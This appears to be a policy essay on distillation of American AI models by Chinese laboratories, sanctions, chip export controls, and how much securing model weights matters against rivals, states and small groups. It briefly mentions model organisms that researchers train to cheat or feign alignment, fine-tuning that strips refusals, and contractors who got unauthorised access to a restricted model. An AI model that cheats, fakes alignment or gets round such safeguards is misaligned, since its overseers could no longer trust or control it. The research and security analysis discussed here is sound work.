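In Chengdu, US Commerce Department officials told Chinese regulators that collecting the outputs of American models could in some cases amount to intellectual-property theft. According to a US official quoted by Reuters in AsiaOne, the regulators defended distillation as a standard technique for developing AI. They said they were open to acting against conduct that did amount to theft, but made no concrete promises.

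The Chinese officials are right that distillation is a standard technique, but their answer, as reported, does not address fake accounts or disguised traffic. Their offer to act against theft also commits them to little while it is unclear, even in American law, whether collecting a model's outputs is theft.

### Would sanctions work?

In March, a Just Security article argued that Chinese laboratories gain a great deal from distillation and risk almost nothing, since resellers replace closed accounts within hours. It proposed escalating penalties, with clear conditions for lifting them. The Commerce Department would first put DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on the Entity List. If they continued, the president would bar American cloud companies from renting them computing power for training, and would sanction resellers and the individual engineers and executives involved. Freezing the laboratories'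 own assets would be the last resort.

Zhipu's history gives some reason to doubt that the Entity List deters distillation. The Commerce Department put Zhipu on the list in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military, yet Anthropic accuses the company of distilling Claude in June and July 2026. However, Zhipu could not have got off the list by not distilling Claude, so its case doesn't show how a company would respond to a penalty that depended on distillation.

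In *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Lawfare, 2026), Uren doubts that the government can shut down the resellers. China's grey market in American AI also serves professors, students, programmers and hobbyists, who can pay 70% to 90% less than the official price. Suppliers provide foreign phone numbers and fake identity documents, and some travel to poor countries to recruit people who will complete identity checks in person. Resellers also make money by selling their customers' conversations to model developers. Because ordinary customers fund the market, it would survive even if no laboratory ordered a distillation campaign.

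This is a good argument against relying on account checks, but a weaker one against sanctions on laboratories. Hobbyists' conversations are also less useful than millions of requests designed to teach a particular skill. Uren agrees that acting against specific companies is more promising, but doubts that Washington will do it. In mid-June, Reuters reported that the administration had planned to add more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, to the Entity List, but held back to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. China could retaliate by restricting exports of critical minerals, as it has done before. The main obstacle to sanctions is therefore the damage they could do to the wider trade relationship, and distillation alone may not seem important enough to justify it.

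The two sides also disagree about what would happen if the United States did nothing. Pat Harrigan, a sponsor of the AI Cyber Defense Act, told Johnson that China may be choosing to stay six to twelve months behind at 5% to 10% of the cost, so that it can overtake American companies when their funding falters. Kevin Xu, whom Lambert quotes in Interconnects, expects that companies that depend on distillation will never learn how to take the lead, and that cutting them off might force them to learn. Neither has much evidence, but if Xu is right, successful sanctions could strengthen those companies in the long term.

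### Who else would the rules affect?

Lambert worries mainly that broad rules would hurt Americans more than Chinese laboratories, which would probably ignore the rules. Much of the open research in the United States depends on distillation. Nvidia's Nemotron models learned largely from Chinese open-weight models, and the Olmo models learned from a mixture of open and closed ones. Distillation is also hard to define. A researcher might use GPT's answers to train a small program that converts PDFs to text, then train a new model on millions of converted pages. Lambert asks whether the new model counts as distilled from GPT.

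Lambert does not expect Congress to ban open models outright. He worries that legal uncertainty would deter universities and small companies from using Chinese open-weight models, because the models' developers may have distilled Claude or GPT. He estimates that building an American replacement and winning users for it would take at least six months, and by then many researchers would have moved to other work. He would rather call the misconduct jailbreaking or abuse than distillation.

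FDD Action's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), an endorsement by an advocacy group, replies that the bill protects legitimate research because it exempts distillation authorised by the model's owner. This exemption covers only research the provider chooses to allow, and the provider can change its terms at any time. *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law* (Maldonado, 2026) supports the bill but argues that Congress should base it on account fraud combined with systematic extraction, rather than on private terms of service. It also recommends explicit protection for academic research and security testing, and a public summary of the evidence against each company on the list. The summary matters because most of the evidence is likely to come from the companies' American competitors.

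These changes would also help answer the charge of hypocrisy. Musk joined others in making it after Anthropic's February report, calling the company "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale". Just Security replies that copyright owners can sue American laboratories in American courts, that the Chinese campaigns used fraud to get around access restrictions, and that the government has a security interest whether or not the laboratories behaved well. This is a reasonable defence of a rule against fraudulent access by companies with military ties, but it doesn't justify a general rule that lets AI companies train on everyone's text and stops anyone from training on theirs.

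### Do chip controls matter more or less?

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China in order to limit Chinese laboratories' computing power. FDD Action describes distillation as a loophole in these controls, and Just Security says it undercuts their logic. Anthropic agrees in its February post that distillation undermines the controls, but argues that distillation at scale requires advanced chips and that this makes the controls more important.

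A simple example shows how both can be true. Suppose a leader has 100 units of computing power and a follower has 10, and distillation makes each of the follower's units as useful as three. The follower then performs as if it had 30 units. If stricter controls reduce its supply to 5 units, it performs as if it had 15. Distillation has undercut the controls, because the follower is still better off than it was with 10 units and no distillation. But the stricter controls have also reduced its effective computing power by 15 units, compared with 5 if it had not been distilling, because distillation makes each unit more useful.

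This depends on distillation making chips more valuable instead of replacing them. The follower needs almost no computing power to collect the text, and little to train on it. The lower estimate of the text described in Anthropic's September report is 95 billion tokens. Training a model the size of DeepSeek's V3 on that text once would take less than 1% of the computation DeepSeek used to pretrain V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. Anthropic's claim is therefore weak if it refers only to extracting and imitating answers.

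Chip export controls constrain pretraining, reinforcement learning and serving customers much more than they constrain distillation, because a follower still needs its own chips for all three. DeepSeek's reported behaviour fits this. Just Security cites a senior US official who said in February that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on smuggled Nvidia Blackwell chips. That would have been an odd risk to take if the answers of American models were a good substitute for chips.

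Chip policy also affects how well sanctions could deter distillation. In January the administration began to consider sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to Chinese commercial buyers case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. A laboratory added to the Entity List could lose the chance to buy these chips. Stricter general controls weaken that threat, because a laboratory that already could not buy the chips legally would have less to lose.

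## Does distillation make secret weights less decisive?

RAND's case for guarding weights compares a thief with a developer who pays the full cost of training a frontier model. Most developers catching up to the frontier now pay much less, so a better comparison is how much a thief gains over someone who has only the frontier model's outputs, open models and a modest budget.

### Four starting points

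The table compares the thief with three kinds of developer who never get the weights. The entries are rough estimates.

| Starting point | Capability reached | Delay | Computing power still needed | Breadth | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights | The same as the stolen model | Days to weeks after the theft | Enough to run the model | Everything the model can do | Trained refusals, which the thief can remove; no classifiers |
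| A closed model's outputs | Near the frontier on skills the text covers, lower on private tests and long tasks | About 4 to 8 months for leading Chinese laboratories | A base model and large-scale reinforcement learning | Uneven | Mostly what the developer adds |
| An open-weight model and a small budget | Somewhat above the open model in one or two skills | The open model's lag plus days or weeks | A few GPU hours to a few thousand | The open model's, sometimes narrower after training | The open model's, which fine-tuning often weakens |
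| Published research only | Comparable to Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Microsoft's case | Months to years | Roughly 10²⁵ operations | Depends on the pretraining data | What the developer adds |

A thief needs chips to run a stolen model, but far fewer than a developer does. Frontier companies do not publish the size of their models, so this example uses Inkling, an open-weight model from Thinking Machines. Its 975 billion weights take up 1.95 terabytes at two bytes each, which would fit in the memory of 25 chips with 80 gigabytes apiece. Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* also describes a compressed version, which at about half a byte per weight would fit on seven. Serving the public would take many more chips, but a spy agency would not need to do that.

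The delay for developers who buy outputs is based on companies such as Moonshot and Z.ai, which have good researchers and a lot of their own computing power. A buyer without those would be further behind.

Published research can take a follower far. Epoch AI cites AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release, although little about it was public. But AlphaFold 2 needed far less computing power than a frontier language model. Epoch AI also notes that a follower who learned a leader's methods on the day of a release would still need perhaps three months for a training run, and the leader would keep improving meanwhile.

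### What the thief gains

A simple model puts a number on the thief's advantage. Let *L* be the follower's lag in months, *T* the thief's lag, and *r* the number of points by which the best score on a capability index rises each year. Secrecy is then worth

V = r × (L − T) / 12

If the Chinese lag is the average seven months, the thief is one month behind, and the Epoch Capabilities Index rises 14 points a year, V is 14 × 6/12 = 7 points. In Epoch AI's data, that is about the gap between Claude Opus 4 (143.1) and GPT-5 (150.0), which came out less than three months later. Seven points is a clear advantage, but companies using the ordinary methods have opened gaps of that size in a single release.

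The result depends heavily on the inputs.

| Follower's lag (months) | Thief's lag (months) | Points per year | Value of secrecy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 7.0 |
| 4 | 1 | 14 | 3.5 |
| 14 | 1 | 14 | 15.2 |
| 7 | 4 | 14 | 3.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 28 | 14.0 |

The first three rows use the average, shortest and longest lags that Epoch AI has measured. Comparing individual models would be too noisy to narrow this range. In late 2025, Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max scored 145.3. This 8.7-point gap is close to the 8.2 points expected from a seven-month lag, but Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges for the two models overlap.

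Security measures can delay a thief even when they do not prevent the theft. A thief who can copy only one megabyte per second without setting off an alarm would need 23 days to copy a two-terabyte file. At a quarter of that speed, it would take three months, by which time the model would be less valuable.

The last row of the table allows for faster progress. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on protecting AI companies' internal models, cites a British government assessment that capabilities on benchmark tasks now double at least every four months, compared with every eight months before. No formula converts these doublings into index points, but if the index also rose twice as fast, a six-month lead would be worth 14 points instead of 7. So when progress speeds up, a follower who stays seven months behind falls further behind in ability, and stealing the weights becomes more valuable.

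A single theft gives only a temporary lead, because the stolen model does not improve. A follower seven months behind catches up with that model six months after the thief gets it running. To stay ahead for longer, the thief has to steal again or train the model further.

In the model, distillation makes secrecy less decisive by shortening *L*, but nobody knows by how much. If the follower would have been eight months behind without distillation, distillation has reduced the value of secrecy from seven months of progress to six. If the follower would have been 14 months behind, distillation has reduced it from 13 months to six, or by more than half. So the answer depends on how much of the followers' progress comes from distillation, and the evidence on that is poor.

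### Cheap skills and second-hand teachers

The lag varies widely around the average, depending on the skill. Epoch AI expects distillation to save much more computing power for a narrow skill than for broad ability, and a follower who wants only one skill needs little text. Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if it yields at least about 10,000 transcripts and training on them meaningfully improves a model's coding, hacking or biology. This definition appears in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's account of Anthropic's assessment of its own models. Anthropic tested its defences by fine-tuning base models on transcripts of real use. The defences clearly reduced the models' gains in coding and hacking, so training on unprotected transcripts must have improved those skills. The results for biology were mixed.

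A closed provider can withhold its token probabilities and close a distiller's account. But if the distiller publishes the student's weights, anyone can download the student, read all its token probabilities and use it as a teacher for on-policy distillation. The original provider can't stop them by closing an account.

Sequoia's *To Distill, or Not to Distill?*, an essay from a venture capital firm, describes such a chain, in which Chinese companies allegedly train on American models and publish the weights, and Western companies then lawfully train on the Chinese models. Sequoia's example is Inkling, which Thinking Machines released on 15 July 2026. Axios also reported in *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) that Inkling's training data included text from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

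Thinking Machines gives a more detailed account of its own model, Inkling, which it pretrained from scratch on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video. With 41 billion active weights, and at the usual six operations per active weight per token, pretraining took about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations. The company began post-training by fine-tuning the model on text from open-weight models, including Kimi K2.5. This step used a small fraction of the computing power. Most of the rest went to reinforcement learning, with more than 30 million attempts.

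The table lists some of Thinking Machines' published scores, in percent. The last row shows how well each model handled adversarial requests about weapons and violence that it should refuse.

| Test | Kimi K2.5 | Inkling | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, text only (expert questions) | 29.4 | 29.7 | 53.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 87.9 | 87.2 | 92.6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 50.7 | 54.3 | 80.0 |
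| Terminal Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 51.3 | 63.8 | 84.6 |
| SimpleQA Verified (factual recall) | 36.9 | 43.9 | 68.3 |
| FORTRESS, adversarial requests | 54.1 | 78.0 | 96.0 |

Inkling matched or beat Kimi K2.5 on most tests. A distilled model can become more capable than its teacher if it goes on to do a lot of reinforcement learning. Interconnected argues that it never can, which may be true of a model that only imitates its teacher. Inkling also handled adversarial requests much better than Kimi K2.5, because Thinking Machines trained it for safety separately.

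It is harder to say how much of Inkling's capability came from Kimi, or how much of Kimi's came from Claude. A step that uses a small share of the computing power can still matter a great deal, since reinforcement learning may need a few good examples to start. Thinking Machines has not published a comparison with a version that skipped this step, and no one has traced a particular skill from Claude through Kimi to Inkling. Sequoia considers the legal route more important than how much capability came through it. An American company could lawfully learn from a Chinese open model, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms would have prohibited it from using GPT or Claude in the same way.

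Inkling can now be a teacher itself. Willison, a programmer who writes about new models, notes that its Apache 2.0 licence allows anyone to use and modify it. Developers can keep using a student published this way, but it will become outdated. Sequoia mentions a Reuters report that Chinese authorities have discussed restricting foreign access to advanced models. If they did, Western developers would keep the models they had already downloaded but would have to find newer teachers elsewhere.

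For now, second-hand teachers perform well below the original model. Fable 5 beat Inkling by about 26 points on SWE-Bench Pro and about 24 on both Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA. A developer who relies on open-weight teachers gets full token probabilities, but from a model several months behind.

### What only the weights provide

Someone who steals a model's weights gets all of its skills at once, while a distiller has to decide what to ask the model. The thief can also use the model for on-policy distillation or retrain it to remove its refusals.

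According to the blogger's account of Anthropic's risk report, Claude Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only by invitation because of its skill at hacking. Fable 5 runs with more classifiers. A customer who distils Fable 5 gets text that has passed through those classifiers, whereas someone who stole its weights would have Mythos 5.

Companies also hold versions of their models that they don't sell, and *Closing the AI Security Gap* lists several kinds. "Helpful-only" models have no trained safeguards, and companies use them for testing. Other models get extra training, for example on biological data, to find out how dangerous a model could become. Researchers also build "model organisms", which they train to cheat or to pretend to be aligned. Many of these are variants of public models and would not score much higher than them on a capability index, so the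 formula above misses most of the harm a thief could do with them.

Some unreleased models are more capable than any on sale. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed one, called Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff used it heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data, and that the company had no plans to release it. A rival who stole such a model could use it to help with research as well as study it.

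The size of the internal lead depends on the measure. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, or about a month of progress. But on a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's own researchers, it scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. He suspects the index understates Model 2 because Anthropic did not train it for a wide range of skills.

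By November the lead seems to have grown. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources, who described unreleased models at both companies as far more powerful than the public ones. An Anthropic mathematician had used one to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The sources gave no index scores, so the size of the lead in this calculation has to be an assumption. A thief who took Model 2 would gain 1.5 points on top of the original 7, for a total of 8.5. If the thief instead took an unreleased model ten points ahead of the public ones, the total would be 17.

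### Does withholding a model restore the value of secrecy?

Many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe the strongest models can be safely released, according to Mills, and both companies have debated keeping future frontier models for internal use. Distillers would then lose access to their best teacher models. Epoch AI lists withholding models among the ways leading companies could make it hard for followers to keep up.

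How well withholding a model would work depends on how much followers need its outputs. Suppose a company finishes a model today and withholds it for six months. A follower who needs the outputs, and usually takes seven months to match a released model, would match this one after 13 months. A follower who could match it in seven months without the outputs would be unaffected. A thief who had the model running after one month would be 12 months ahead of the first follower and six months ahead of the second. At 14 points a year, those leads would be 14 points and 7 points.

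Interconnected predicts that gated or delayed releases would set followers back temporarily at most. That may be too confident, but followers could certainly keep using older closed models and each other's open ones.

Some outputs of withheld models can also leak, because it is difficult to completely seal off a model that thousands of employees and contractors use. In April 2026 a few contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to get an access key. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that they could use Mythos Preview, then available only to selected partners, for roughly two weeks. Nobody took the weights. Anthropic closed the route the day an outside tip alerted it.

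A company may deliberately pass some of a withheld model's ability to the public. If Anthropic trains its public models on data from Model 2, anyone who distils those public models also gains a little of Model 2's ability. Mills also describes a proposal to keep the most capable models inside the companies and offer outside access through products for business, science and mathematics. A follower could collect the outputs of those products too, though they would cover fewer skills. An announcement can also help followers. A rival that learns that a model has proved the Riemann hypothesis knows that the goal is achievable, just as DeepSeek knew its own goal was achievable after OpenAI released o1.

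A larger problem is that withholding a model makes its weights a better target. According to the blogger's summary, Anthropic's risk report acknowledges that stealing the weights becomes more attractive by comparison as the company checks its customers more strictly and protects its outputs better. The weights are not yet safe from the most capable thieves. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report that security assessments place OpenAI and Anthropic at or below level 3 of RAND's five levels. Level 3 should stop criminals but not the hackers of a capable state. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). But Anthropic's own August report says that its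 security is not meant to stop sophisticated insiders or state hackers with new attack methods, and that no frontier developer does better.

Withholding a model therefore makes the secrecy of its weights valuable again, but does not restore that secrecy. An Anthropic spokesperson made a related point to Mills: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

Commercial pressure also discourages companies from withholding models. Wildeford and Bearman, in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, point out that several companies judge a release by its "marginal risk", the danger it adds to what is already available. If distillation helps Chinese companies publish capable models with weak safeguards, an American company can argue that releasing its own adds little danger. Releases by followers may therefore make leaders less willing to hold a model back for long.

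### A rival laboratory

A rival laboratory wants to sell competitive models for years, but stolen weights would give it a one-time advantage of about six months. It could hardly sell the stolen model openly, because the owner might recognise it. The laboratory could still use the model privately to write code or as a teacher for its own models.

Training methods would be worth more to such a company because they would improve every model it built afterwards and spare it many experiments. Keeping methods secret would therefore hinder a rival most, if it were possible. But methods are much harder to contain than weights, and Epoch AI notes that researchers at other companies can often reconstruct an idea from public hints.

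Early results from Anthropic's newer safeguards suggest that outputs are easier to control. Existing security around weights is meant to stop corporate espionage. A company worried mainly about commercial rivals would probably get more from spending its next dollar on protecting outputs than on protecting weights, unless it suspects that a government would steal the weights and pass them on.

### A state

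A state has the hackers to steal weights, the chips to run them and no need to reveal that it has them. It would most want the models that distillers cannot access, such as unreleased ones and versions without safeguards.

A six-month lead could be very valuable here. The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster* reports that Mythos found more than 10,000 serious software vulnerabilities in its first month of testing. A state that had such a model before defenders did could use some of those flaws to break into systems and install backdoors, and defenders would not undo that by getting the same model later. The theft would then remain valuable long after the model had lost its lead.

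Guarding weights is the most effective defence against this threat. Guarding outputs also helps, since a state can benefit from what its companies distil, but it cannot protect a model that is not for sale. Guarding training methods matters if the state wants to build its own frontier models and has the chips to do so.

### A small group that wants one dangerous skill

A criminal or terrorist group is unlikely to get past level 3 security, and without a large supply of chips, it has no use for a company's training methods. It also does not need the best model at everything. It can try to trick a public model into helping, open accounts under false names, or download an open-weight model and fine-tune it to stop refusing requests.

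According to Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026), the company's cases of misuse between December 2025 and August 2026 all involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not the more capable Mythos. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* mentions a group of Chinese undergraduates who ran an operation for producing exploits. Anthropic can observe only what people do on its own services, so these cases don't show how often such groups use open-weight models, which no provider monitors.

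The main protections against this threat are the provider's controls on outputs and developers' decisions about which weights to publish. Distillation matters mainly because it may make the next open-weight model better at the dangerous skill. The text a group could buy from a closed provider is less worrying because classifiers should block much of it, though Anthropic's mixed results in biology are a reason for caution.

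Guarding frontier weights still matters in one case. If a thief published a stolen model, any small group could download it, and nobody could take it back. That would be worse than any distillation campaign reported so far, because the public would get the whole model, including skills the provider had blocked.

### Guarding weights alone

Protecting only the weights would address the threat from states, against which current security is weakest. It would leave a rival laboratory about as far behind as it is now, and a small group could still use public and open-weight models. It would also leave training methods unprotected. *Closing the AI Security Gap* suggests that companies extend their inventories of internal models to include algorithms and training data, and consider protecting those as well.

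Better security for weights is still worth paying for, but some models need it more than others. The essay proposes starting with internal models that are more dangerous than the best public one, either because they are more capable or because they lack safeguards. The lag model supports this. A closed model that came out a year ago gives a thief little that a follower could not get from a newer open-weight model, while an unreleased one may be worth more than twice the original 7 points. The burden on companies is another reason to be selective. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official whom Mehta quotes, says they would have to isolate systems from outside networks and restrict what employees can see, which could slow their research.

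If a company cuts off distillers before it has secured its weights, it gives states a stronger reason to steal the weights, so protections against distillation and theft should improve together. The presidential memorandum of June 2026 nominally covers both.

Sequoia goes further and proposes that frontier companies sell approved Western firms the right to train on their outputs, with a delay and without the most sensitive skills. As an investor in AI companies, Sequoia could profit from this. But the lag model suggests that if open-weight models already trail the frontier by about seven months, selling training rights to a model of that age would give away little general ability that developers could not find elsewhere. It would also make Western developers less dependent on Chinese companies as teachers. If frontier companies sold rights to their newest models, however, the students' published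 weights could shorten the lag for everyone, including the companies that the sellers had tried to exclude.
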